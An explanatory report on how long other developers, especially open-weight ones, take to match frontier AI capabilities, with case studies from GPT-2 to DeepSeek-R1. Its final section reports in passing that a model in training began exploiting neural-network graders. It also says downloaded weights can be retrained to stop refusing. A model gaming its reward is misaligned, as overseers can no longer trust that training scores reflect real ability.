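# How long less cautious developers take to replicate frontier AI capabilities

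## What counts as replication and how the delay is measured

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that handle many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry or searching code for security holes. Every model that set a new record on the research group Epoch AI's scale of ability between March 2023 and August 2026 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. When one of these companies shows a new ability, other developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, tend to release models with a similar ability some months later, often as files that anyone can download.

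Estimates of the delay vary a good deal, mostly because they define it differently. An October 2025 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, puts the average delay for downloadable models at around three months. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts it at approximately one year, in the caption to a chart that uses the same Epoch scale.

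### Why the delay matters

A laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in its model usually adds safeguards before release, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters, user monitoring and access limits. These safeguards restrict only users of that laboratory's model. Once another developer offers the same ability without them, people with bad intentions can use that developer's model instead. The delay before this happens is the time defenders and governments have to prepare.

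A longer delay gives people more time to prepare, though they may not use it. Bengio and colleagues list measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling vaccines, splitting computer networks into segments so that an intrusion cannot spread, and keeping offline backups. They also found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against harms from AI.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, put the point as a mathematical condition. Suppose a laboratory gives a model to selected defenders first and releases it to everybody at a later date $\tau$. The head start is worth something only if the defenders finish deploying their protection, at time $T_P$, before the attackers find an adequate substitute elsewhere, at time $T_S$, and before the public release:

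$$T_P < \min\{T_S, \tau\}$$

If both waiting times are exponential, meaning that each event has a constant chance of happening per unit of time, the probability that the defenders make it is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish and $\lambda_S$ the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute. Commey sets $\lambda_S$ at 0.95 for illustration, which means an average wait of about 1.05 years. Take defenders who need six months on average and a window of six months. They get there in time in about 52% of cases. Doubling the window to a year raises that to 64%, and no window, however long, can raise it above 68%, because some attackers find a substitute first anyway. Doubling the defenders' speed and leaving the window at six months gives 74%. The rates are invented, but they show why the same delay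 can be ample for one group of defenders and useless to another.

Withholding a model delays only the people who have no other route to the ability. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal a model, train its own on a hosted model's outputs, or use a foreign equivalent. The volunteers who maintain a software library mostly can't. In Commey's baseline, restriction leaves ordinary defenders without the ability for 1.43 years on average, and sophisticated attackers for 1.05 years. This doesn't settle the matter in favour of release, because release also equips low-skilled attackers who had no substitute. The date on which a rival model appears is therefore only a rough guide to when any particular attacker or defender gets the ability.

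### The frontier, open weights and caution

The frontier at a given date is the highest level of capability any publicly known model has reached. A frontier demonstration is the first public evidence that a model has a given capability at a given level. Both definitions exclude anything a laboratory has built but not disclosed.

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. A closed model is available only through its developer's service or through hosts the developer approves. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from total secrecy to total openness. The first four, which people usually call closed, are no access, use through an application such as a chatbot, use through other software,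 and permission to adjust the model on the developer's servers. The last three levels allow people to download the weights alone, the weights with training data and code under a restrictive licence, or everything without restriction.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what developers release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers who publish weights keep back the training data and the full code, so outsiders can adapt the model but can't rebuild it from scratch. The weights are what matter for misuse, because someone who has them can retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing, or delete the code that filters its answers, and nobody can recall the copies.

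In this report, a less cautious developer is one that releases a capability with weaker testing, safeguards or access limits than the laboratory that first showed it. The difference is a matter of degree and can be large. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should publish the weights of an advanced model, and observed that one company may freely publish, with minimal evaluation, what another considers too dangerous to release openly.

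In most of the data on delays, open-weight models in effect stand in for the models of less cautious developers, because anyone can look up whether a model's weights are available, whereas rating a developer's caution takes judgement. But the match is imperfect. An open release can involve a fair amount of caution. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained versions of them for harmful uses and, as Bengio and colleagues recount, reported that these did not reach its thresholds for high capability. A company can also run a closed service with weak safeguards. Some companies do both kinds of release. Alibaba, for example, has published the weights of smaller Qwen models while offering its largest ones only as a service.

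### One scale for many tests

Deciding whether one model has reached another's level requires a scale. A single test makes a poor scale because strong models soon score close to 100% on it and different developers report results on different tests. A composite index combines many tests into one number. The version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that Bengio and colleagues reproduced combined 39 tests.

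The method resembles comparing pupils who sat different exams. If pupils who sat both exams did worse on the first, a good mark on the first should count for more. If enough pupils sat both exams, statisticians can estimate the difficulty of the exams and the ability of the pupils together, using a method called item response theory. The units are arbitrary. The ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at 150, and the other scores are relative to those.

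Flaws in individual tests carry over to any index built from them. If a test's questions are public, a developer can train on them, or keep adjusting a model until it does well on that style of question without getting much better at anything else. A held-out benchmark, whose questions are private, prevents the first and makes the second harder. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimize more for the public ones. If so, public tests understate the delay. The choice of test and method can change the estimated delay considerably. Evaluators' estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, range from about two months to about eight.

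### Months behind and points behind

The time lag is the number of months between a frontier demonstration and another developer's model reaching the same level. The capability gap is the difference in score between the frontier and that developer on a given date. On a chart of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two curves and the gap is the vertical distance.

The number of months that a gap in ECI points represents depends on the pace of progress. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI found that the frontier has since risen by 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. A follower 6 points behind is about five months behind at the faster pace and a year behind at the slower one. A wider gap in points therefore doesn't necessarily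 mean that followers are taking longer, because the leaders may just have sped up.

### Where the clock starts and stops

A laboratory trains a model, tests it, announces it and releases it, and months can pass between the end of training and the release. The end of training would be the fairest point from which to measure how long others take to replicate the model, but outsiders seldom know that date. Some models are never released. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the true gap because leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

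That leaves two usable starting points, the announcement and the general release. From the announcement, rivals learn that the capability is possible and defenders learn that they should prepare for it. The general release comes later, and lets outsiders check the claim and rivals begin collecting the model's answers to train on.

The measured lag can differ by months depending on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025. In the table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, o3 scores 147.27, and the first open-weight model to exceed it is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (148.22), released on January 27, 2026. The lag is 9.4 months from o3's release, or 13.2 months from its announcement. The score belongs to the April version of o3, so the 13.2-month figure assumes that the December version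 was about as good.

The end date is just as hard to fix, because the follower, too, may announce a model, then offer it as a service, and only then publish the weights. An announcement alone gives nobody access to the model. A service does, but the developer can still monitor accounts and close them. Publishing the weights permanently gives up that control, so it is the natural end date if the concern is misuse without safeguards. For a defender worried about any less careful provider, the start of the service is the better date.

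The delay also depends on which developers count as followers. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro after six weeks, but one leader passing another has little to do with the loss of safeguards. By Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, offered only as a service, passed Gemini 3 Pro's level after 6.0 months. The first downloadable model to do so was Moonshot's Kimi K3, after 7.9 months, based on its release date in the table, July 16, 2026. Commey, however, cites Kimi K3 as an example of a staged or compute-intensive release, where effective access begins only once the weights and the means of using them are available. If Alibaba's safeguards were weaker than Google's, counting only open-weight models would date the loss of safeguards nearly two months too late.

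### A worked example: Kimi K2.6

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.60 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table. The four comparisons with closed models below use the same table.

| Comparison | Closed model | Score | Release date | Result for Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First closed model above it | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 | November 18, 2025 | 5.0 months |
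| Last frontier model it passed | GPT-5 Pro | 150.21 | October 7, 2025 | 6.4 months |
| The frontier model before that | GPT-5 | 150.00 | August 7, 2025 | 8.4 months |
| Best model on April 20, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.73 | March 5, 2026 | 6.1 points |

The first two rows differ because the frontier moves in jumps. It stayed at 150.21 from October 7 until November 18, then rose to 153.45, skipping Kimi K2.6's level of 151.60. Five months is how long the frontier had been above that level, not how long Moonshot took to match Gemini 3 Pro, which Kimi K2.6 didn't match. The lag behind a model that the follower has equalled is 6.4 months.

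The figure of 8.4 months is right for GPT-5 itself, but it measures the lag behind the frontier only if GPT-5 Pro is excluded. There is a case for excluding it, since it is a version of GPT-5 and scores only 0.21 points higher. Under the strict definition of the frontier, though, GPT-5 Pro counts because it set a record. Another of OpenAI's enhanced versions, o3-pro (148.13, June 2025), doesn't affect the delay, because it came out before GPT-5 and scores lower.

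The delay should be measured only against models that were at the frontier when they came out. Kimi K2.6 also outscores GPT-5.4 mini, a small model that OpenAI had released 34 days earlier, but GPT-5.4 mini never came near the frontier, so this result doesn't show that Moonshot was about a month behind.

The capability gap goes out of date faster than any other number in the table. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro (159.35), which widened the gap from 6.1 points to nearly 7.8 even though Kimi K2.6's capabilities had not changed.

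All these scores are estimates. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, 148.44 to 159.28, contains the scores of all four closed models in the table, so its 1.4-point lead over GPT-5 Pro is weak evidence that it is more capable. The treatment of near-ties also affects the average lag. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI gives an average of four months if a statistical tie counts as catching up, and six if the follower must score strictly higher.

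Scores also change when the index is refitted to include new results. In Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.00, GPT-5 Pro 150.29, Gemini 3 Pro 153.06 and GPT-5.4 Pro 158.55. The order of these four models is the same, so the lags stay at 5.0 and 6.4 months, but the gap on April 20 grows to 7.55 points. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on April 7, rises from just below GPT-5 to just above GPT-5 Pro, so Kimi K2.6 is no longer the first Chinese model to reach that level. By July, the lag was 4.4 months, measured from when the frontier first exceeded Kimi K3's score of 157.33.

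### Matching a score and matching a capability

An index score is an average over many skills, and two models with the same average can be good at different things. Epoch AI's listed findings for 2026 include an average lag of four months on the general index, six to seven months on an index of cyber capabilities, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. These lags aren't strictly comparable because the dates and models differ, but someone who read only the general figure would expect the cyber capabilities of closed models to spread sooner than they did. Conversely, a developer that concentrates on one skill might match the frontier there while its overall score stays well behind.

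Commey therefore asks when a given actor can first use an adequate substitute for a specified capability. A model may be an adequate substitute at finding software vulnerabilities but not at breaking into a network on its own. The actor must also be able to run the model. Some requirements, such as hardware and skilled staff, can be arranged in parallel, so the slowest one determines the date. The durations of sequential steps, such as downloading a model and then retraining it to remove its safeguards, add up. Someone who downloads a model as demanding as Kimi K3 on the first day its weights are available still lacks the capability if they have no machines large enough to run it.

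## GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4: the replications of 2019 to 2024

OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each the most capable publicly known language model when they appeared. Outsiders published the weights of a model that matched GPT-2 after about six months, and of one that matched GPT-4 after about fifteen months. A downloadable model the same size as GPT-3 took about two years, and one that was clearly as good took nearly three.

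### GPT-2: students overtake a staged release

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only a much smaller version. A version with 345 million parameters followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) attributes this cautious release to concern that more powerful models could do harm, for instance in influence campaigns.

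In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate in Munich with no funding, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish a full-size replication of GPT-2 on July 1 unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's 345-million-parameter version, but he decided not to release the full-size one. This suggests that a student could train a model of that size within about four months of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, but it's weak evidence of how good the model was.

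Two other students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish their model, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenGPT-2, in August 2019. They were master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling. OpenAI had not published GPT-2's training data but had described it as web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, so Gokaslan and Cohen rebuilt the collection from a public archive of Reddit. They took every link with more than three upvotes, extracted the English text, and removed near-duplicates and very short documents. They also removed Wikipedia, because several standard tests draw on it. They adapted the published code of Grover, another text generator, and left its training settings almost unchanged. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided, and noted that slower methods would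 be cheaper.

The students judged the result by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word in a text (lower is better), and reported figures similar to OpenAI's on most datasets. Since OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict text, this is fair evidence of a match. But the figures are the students' own, and they tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers about details of the evaluation, without success. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure what people would do with the output, which was OpenAI's worry.

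OpenAI released its full model in November, so the students cut the period in which outsiders had no such model from about nine months to six. They argued that if two novices could do this, many other people could too. That seems right for anyone who could get $50,000 worth of computing. Their training data spread more widely than their model. Four years later, people were still downloading the collection, OpenWebText, close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

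### GPT-3: the same size without the same ability

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and could often pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request. This time OpenAI published no weights, not even for a smaller version, and offered the model only through its own service.

The best-known attempt to copy GPT-3 came from EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that Leahy had co-founded. EleutherAI published GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in June 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022. GPT-J did about as well as OpenAI's version of GPT-3 at a similar size, but far worse than the full model. GPT-NeoX-20B also performed significantly worse than the full model. EleutherAI trained it with less than a third of the computation that went into GPT-3, on hardware that a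 cloud company lent for free.

Meta then explicitly tried to replicate GPT-3 with OPT-175B, which had the same number of parameters. It released the model in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, but researchers had to apply for the weights. In July 2022 BigScience published BLOOM, a slightly larger model that anyone could download. BigScience was an international collaboration that the company Hugging Face had started and the French state supported with computing time.

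*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, is the most careful attempt to determine whether these two models matched GPT-3's performance as well as its size. Cottier counted a model as a replication if it had the same architecture as the original and its performance on the same tests differed by no more than 2%. OPT-175B just qualified, because it was on average about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on the 14 tests that both developers had reported. The 23 months therefore became the study's headline figure for the replication of GPT-3.

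In a later discussion of the study, Cottier wrote that he probably would not have classed OPT-175B as a successful replication in hindsight. By January 2023 he thought it very likely that both OPT-175B and BLOOM were significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. The test scores were also less reliable than an average suggests. Meta mostly compared its model with the scores OpenAI published in 2020, and it couldn't reproduce GPT-3's score on one reading test through OpenAI's service. OPT-175B always beat GPT-3 on a test of word meanings, but Meta's researchers considered OpenAI's published scores for that test questionable.

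OpenAI had also kept improving the GPT-3 models it sold, mainly by training them to follow instructions. In May 2022, OPT-175B was at best close to the GPT-3 of 2020, while OpenAI's customers were using a better model.

Another candidate was GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) announced in August 2022. Its developers reported that it beat GPT-3 by about one percentage point on a test of general knowledge, four on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and nine on a mixed set of tasks. They had presumably picked results that favored their model, but Cottier still thought it was probably better than GPT-3. But as of October, people had to apply for access to its weights. In mid-November 2022, he was 90% confident that nobody could simply download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

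Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and reported that even the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests. It meant to give the weights only to approved researchers and officials, but by Björkegren's account somebody leaked them on March 3, and from then on anyone could get them. Meta at first tried to undo the leak. If replicating GPT-3 means matching its ability with weights that anyone can get, the delay was 33 months.

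### Cottier's findings on how GPT-3 spread

Cottier examined nine models in detail, seven of them "GPT-3-like" (including GPT-3 itself) and two weaker ones that were interesting for other reasons. A wider survey up to September 2022 found 13 GPT-3-like models. To qualify as GPT-3-like, a model had to be a dense network (one that uses all its parameters for every word) trained to predict text, and its training had to use at least $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, about a third of what GPT-3 took. The count therefore measures scale more than quality, and it includes one Google model that Cottier thought was probably worse than GPT-3.

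DeepMind finished training Gopher, the first model better than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it until about 18 months after the paper. By then other companies had announced comparable models. In May 2021 the South Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA, a Korean-language model with 204 billion parameters, which Cottier gave only even odds of equalling GPT-3. In August 2021 the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs began selling access to Jurassic-1-Jumbo, which has 178 billion parameters. Developers produced nine GPT-3-like models in the two years between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, but made none of the weights widely available.

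Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model had been built by a company that focused on machine learning and had more than $10 million in capital, working either alone or with a university or state body. He found no academic group, very small firm or independent collective that had built one alone. He attributed this mainly to the cost of computing, and secondly to the difficulty of finding people with the right experience.

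His estimates for GPT-3 and OPT-175B give an idea of the sums:

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million (5 to 33) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3) |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million (15 to 130) | $6 million (4 to 10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The brackets show his 90% intervals, in millions of dollars. Much of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from better chips. Meta used a newer generation that could be up to six times as efficient, and also seems to have kept its chips busier. In March 2022 DeepMind published research showing that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculated that applying this finding would have cut the computation for a GPT-3 equivalent by another factor of three.

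A larger computing budget could make up for some lack of skill. Cottier thought that with about $2 million for computing, only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, because nobody else could train efficiently enough and succeed with so few failed runs. With $10 million, he thought, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it, because they could afford to rent machines, waste some of the capacity and restart failed runs. He estimated that computing cost about 16 times as much as labour in an average project of this kind.

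Publications by OpenAI and others also helped, but they saved weeks or months rather than years. In every case Cottier studied, the developers had described the model's architecture and training settings. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings instead of searching for its own, which saved it about a month on GPT-NeoX-20B. The lack of ready-made training code delayed it by about two months, and the lack of a suitable dataset by about four weeks. The lack of code delayed Meta, which had more people and money, by only about two weeks. Free software for training very large models appeared over the same period, and several of the later projects relied on it. Cottier calls this process, in which datasets, tools and smaller models spread first and make the big model easier to copy, a diffusion cascade. OpenWebText is an early example.

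Google and DeepMind, the strongest rivals, already had the engineers, data and machines. Cottier concluded that they were held back instead because, until GPT-3 came out, they hadn't grasped how useful such a model would be or how predictably larger models improve. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, said that DeepMind was already scaling up its models but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and the research behind it, someone else would have taken another six months to make the same discovery, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

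All of this rests on one researcher's estimates for one kind of model. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project and consulted roughly 30 experts, but warned that many of the numbers were uncertain by a factor of ten. The broad ranking of obstacles is more believable than any single figure, because computing cost so much more than everything else.

Cottier gave two reasons why GPT-3 was harder to replicate than GPT-2. Training it took about a hundred times as much computation, and OpenAI had published no smaller versions for others to build on. The students who replicated GPT-2 in 2019 needed $50,000 worth of computing, which a company was willing to donate. A similar donation for GPT-3 in 2020 would have had to be worth millions of dollars.

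### GPT-4: from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, without disclosing the model's size or how it was trained. Epoch AI estimates that training took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3. Rivals with closed models took most of a year to catch up. In December 2023 Google announced Gemini Ultra with higher scores than GPT-4 on most of the tests it reported, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, scores well above GPT-4 on the ECI.

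Meta again led the open developers, and this time it published the weights on purpose. Llama 2, released on July 18, 2023, was much weaker than GPT-4. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) notes that GPT-4 beat both it and the original LLaMA by wide margins at school mathematics and programming. Llama 2 was also weaker than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared the two on four tests, using a scale where the best model of the period gets 100 on each. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and the largest Llama 2 model averaged 39.9.

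In December 2023 the French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, which saves computation by using only some of its parameters for each word. Mistral reported that the model matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most standard tests, but SemiAnalysis says the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo did not close until July 2024. Either way, open models spent 2023 catching up with GPT-3.5, while OpenAI moved on from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo and, in May 2024, GPT-4o.

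Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released on July 23, 2024, was the first open model that observers widely treated as GPT-4's equal. Epoch AI estimates that training it took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, almost twice as many as GPT-4.

Epoch AI published its first large study of the delay in November 2024, led by Cottier, who had since moved there. The study compared the test results and training computation of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. TIME reported that the study found the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and that Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. The delay varied by task, and Özcan and colleagues give the study's range as approximately 5 to 22 months.

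### Which open model passed GPT-4 first

An open model passed GPT-4's original score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, within six months. OpenAI had reported a score of 67% for GPT-4 in March 2023. That August, the start-up Phind announced a score of 69.5% for its adaptation of Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 that Meta had specialized for programming. But when WizardCoder's developers, who had also adapted Code Llama, tested the then-current GPT-4 the same month, it scored 82%. Phind's model was also specialized for programming, and HumanEval's problems are public, so they can end up in a model's training data.

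General ability took much longer to replicate. On the ECI, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 122.11 in Epoch AI's data of October 2025. An open model had passed it by June 7, 2024 at the latest, when Alibaba released Qwen2-72B (125.47). That is about 15 months after the announcement of GPT-4, or 12 months after the version that Epoch AI scored. Google's Gemma 2 27B (122.91) followed two and a half weeks later, though its lead over GPT-4 is too small to mean much. Both models came out before Llama 3.1 405B (128.05). Training Qwen2-72B took about a seventh of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, and training Gemma 2 27B took about a tenth.

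Yet Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* names Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, released that December, as the first downloadable models comparable to GPT-4. The ECI did not exist when Epoch AI wrote this, so people had to weigh separate test results, many of which the developers had reported themselves. The comparison may also have been with the improved GPT-4 models of 2024 rather than the original.

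WeirdML asks a model to solve small machine learning problems that differ from the usual textbook ones, so it has to understand the data it gets. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports WeirdML results for models going back to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Open models took more than a year to match that version, and the first to do so was again Llama 3.1 405B. HumanEval also tests coding, but the delay there was only about five months, probably because practice on typical programming exercises helps a great deal with HumanEval and much less with WeirdML.

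Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months after GPT-4, but it was close to the frontier at the time. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks it second among the 67 models the group tracked at its release. On the ECI it was above Claude 3 Opus (126.79), which was less than five months old, and just below GPT-4o (128.42), which was ten weeks old. Closed models had improved slowly in the year after GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus scores less than five points higher than it. An open model that reached GPT-4's level therefore needed only a little more improvement to pass several of its successors. By the ECI, someone worried about GPT-4's abilities would have had at most about 15 months to prepare, and someone worried about those of Claude 3 Opus would have had less than five.

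### The delay before reasoning models

The table dates each match as the preceding cases do. Where the answer depends on the standard, it has a row for each.

| Demonstration | First comparable model elsewhere | Months | First comparable open-weight model | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 (by size) | HyperCLOVA, May 2021, at the latest | 12 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 25 |
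| GPT-3, May 2020 (by ability) | Gopher, trained December 2020, published December 2021 | 7 or 18 | LLaMA, leaked March 2023 | 33 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 (by the ECI) | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024, at the latest | 12 | Qwen2-72B, June 2024, at the latest | 15 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 (by developers' tests and Epoch AI's 2024 study) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 9 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 |

The delay for open models grew several times over from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and then roughly halved for GPT-4, so the three cases show no consistent trend, and three would be too few to establish one. Computing costs explain the growth fairly well, but they can't explain the fall, since GPT-4 took far more computation than GPT-3. In 2021 the companies able to match GPT-3 mostly kept their models to themselves, but by 2023 Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and others were trying to build the best models they could and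 were publishing the weights. Developers had also learned to get more out of a given amount of computation, as Qwen2-72B shows.

By the end of 2024, estimates of the delay already varied a good deal with the choice of tests. DeepSeek-V3 came out that December, before any open model had caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models. It scores 132.34 on the ECI, above the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130), released six months earlier. SemiAnalysis found it nearly level with GPT-4o (94.1 against 95.5 on its composite), seven months after GPT-4o's release. On an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, however, DeepSeek-V3 only reached the level of Claude 3 Opus. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses that index and therefore puts the delay at 9.8 months, the longest it records for any leading open model.

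Most later measurements of the delay are shorter, such as Epoch AI's averages of 3 to 4 months on the ECI. On the Artificial Analysis index, the delay had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. Tests with private questions are the exception. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. It also found that the gap had been smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its first reasoning model, R1.

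## OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1: replicating step-by-step reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI showed with o1 that a language model becomes much better at mathematics, science and programming when trained to reason at length before answering. A little over four months later, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which was about as good as o1 at competition mathematics and programming. Open-weight developers had taken longer to match GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4.

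### What OpenAI showed and what it withheld

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. The full version followed on December 5, according to *Test-time compute*, an online introduction to the subject.

Researchers already knew that language models do better when users ask them to reason step by step. OpenAI trained o1 to do this well through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training adjusts its weights to make attempts like the good ones more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first one failed.

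The main evidence was a pair of charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rose steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the computation the model used on each question. The computation axis is logarithmic, so each further gain took several times as much computation. GPT-4o solved about 9% of the 2024 problems on a single try, and o1 solved 74%. Taking o1's most common answer out of 64 tries raised its score to 83%, and picking from 1,000 tries with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

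OpenAI published the charts, the test scores and a few examples of o1-preview's reasoning, but the research summary *OpenAI o1* points out that it withheld the training recipe. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly for safety. OpenAI wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it couldn't train that reasoning to look acceptable, and it didn't want to show users unfiltered text. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, since rivals could have used the raw reasoning to train their own models.

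### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the version of its December 2024 model V3 trained only to predict text. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first describes an experiment called R1-Zero, which applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base. DeepSeek skipped the usual first step of training the model on worked examples because it suspected that human examples might limit what the model could discover. It instructed the model only to write its reasoning before its answer.

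In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a program graded them. The program compared final answers to math questions with the known answers, and ran code for programming questions on test cases. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, with a separate reward for following the required format. DeepSeek didn't use another neural network to grade the answers, because models tend to learn to exploit such a grader's errors in long training runs.

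The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, the answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignore the format reward. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is nearly 4, so a rare success on a hard question counts for a lot. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already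 gets hard questions right now and then.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, although DeepSeek didn't reward length, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The model started from V3-Base, which had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues think this enabled it to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

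R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four further stages. The table shows how scores changed on AIME, on GPQA Diamond (difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics) and on AlpacaEval, which rates how well a model answers general requests.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
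|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9% | 75.8% | 24.7% |
| Stage 1 | Trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0% | 66.1% | 50.1% |
| Stage 2 | Reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 70.7% | 55.8% |
| Stage 3 | Trained V3-Base afresh on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 62.1% |
| Stage 4 (R1) | Reinforcement learning for correct, helpful and harmless answers | 79.8% | 71.5% | 87.6% |

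For stage 1, DeepSeek kept R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions and had V3 and human annotators rewrite them in a more natural style. For stage 3, it had the stage 2 model answer each question several times and kept the correct answers, which gave about 600,000 examples of reasoning. It then added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. Stage 4 did use neural networks to judge helpfulness and harmlessness, but only for the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit the networks when they were used for more steps.

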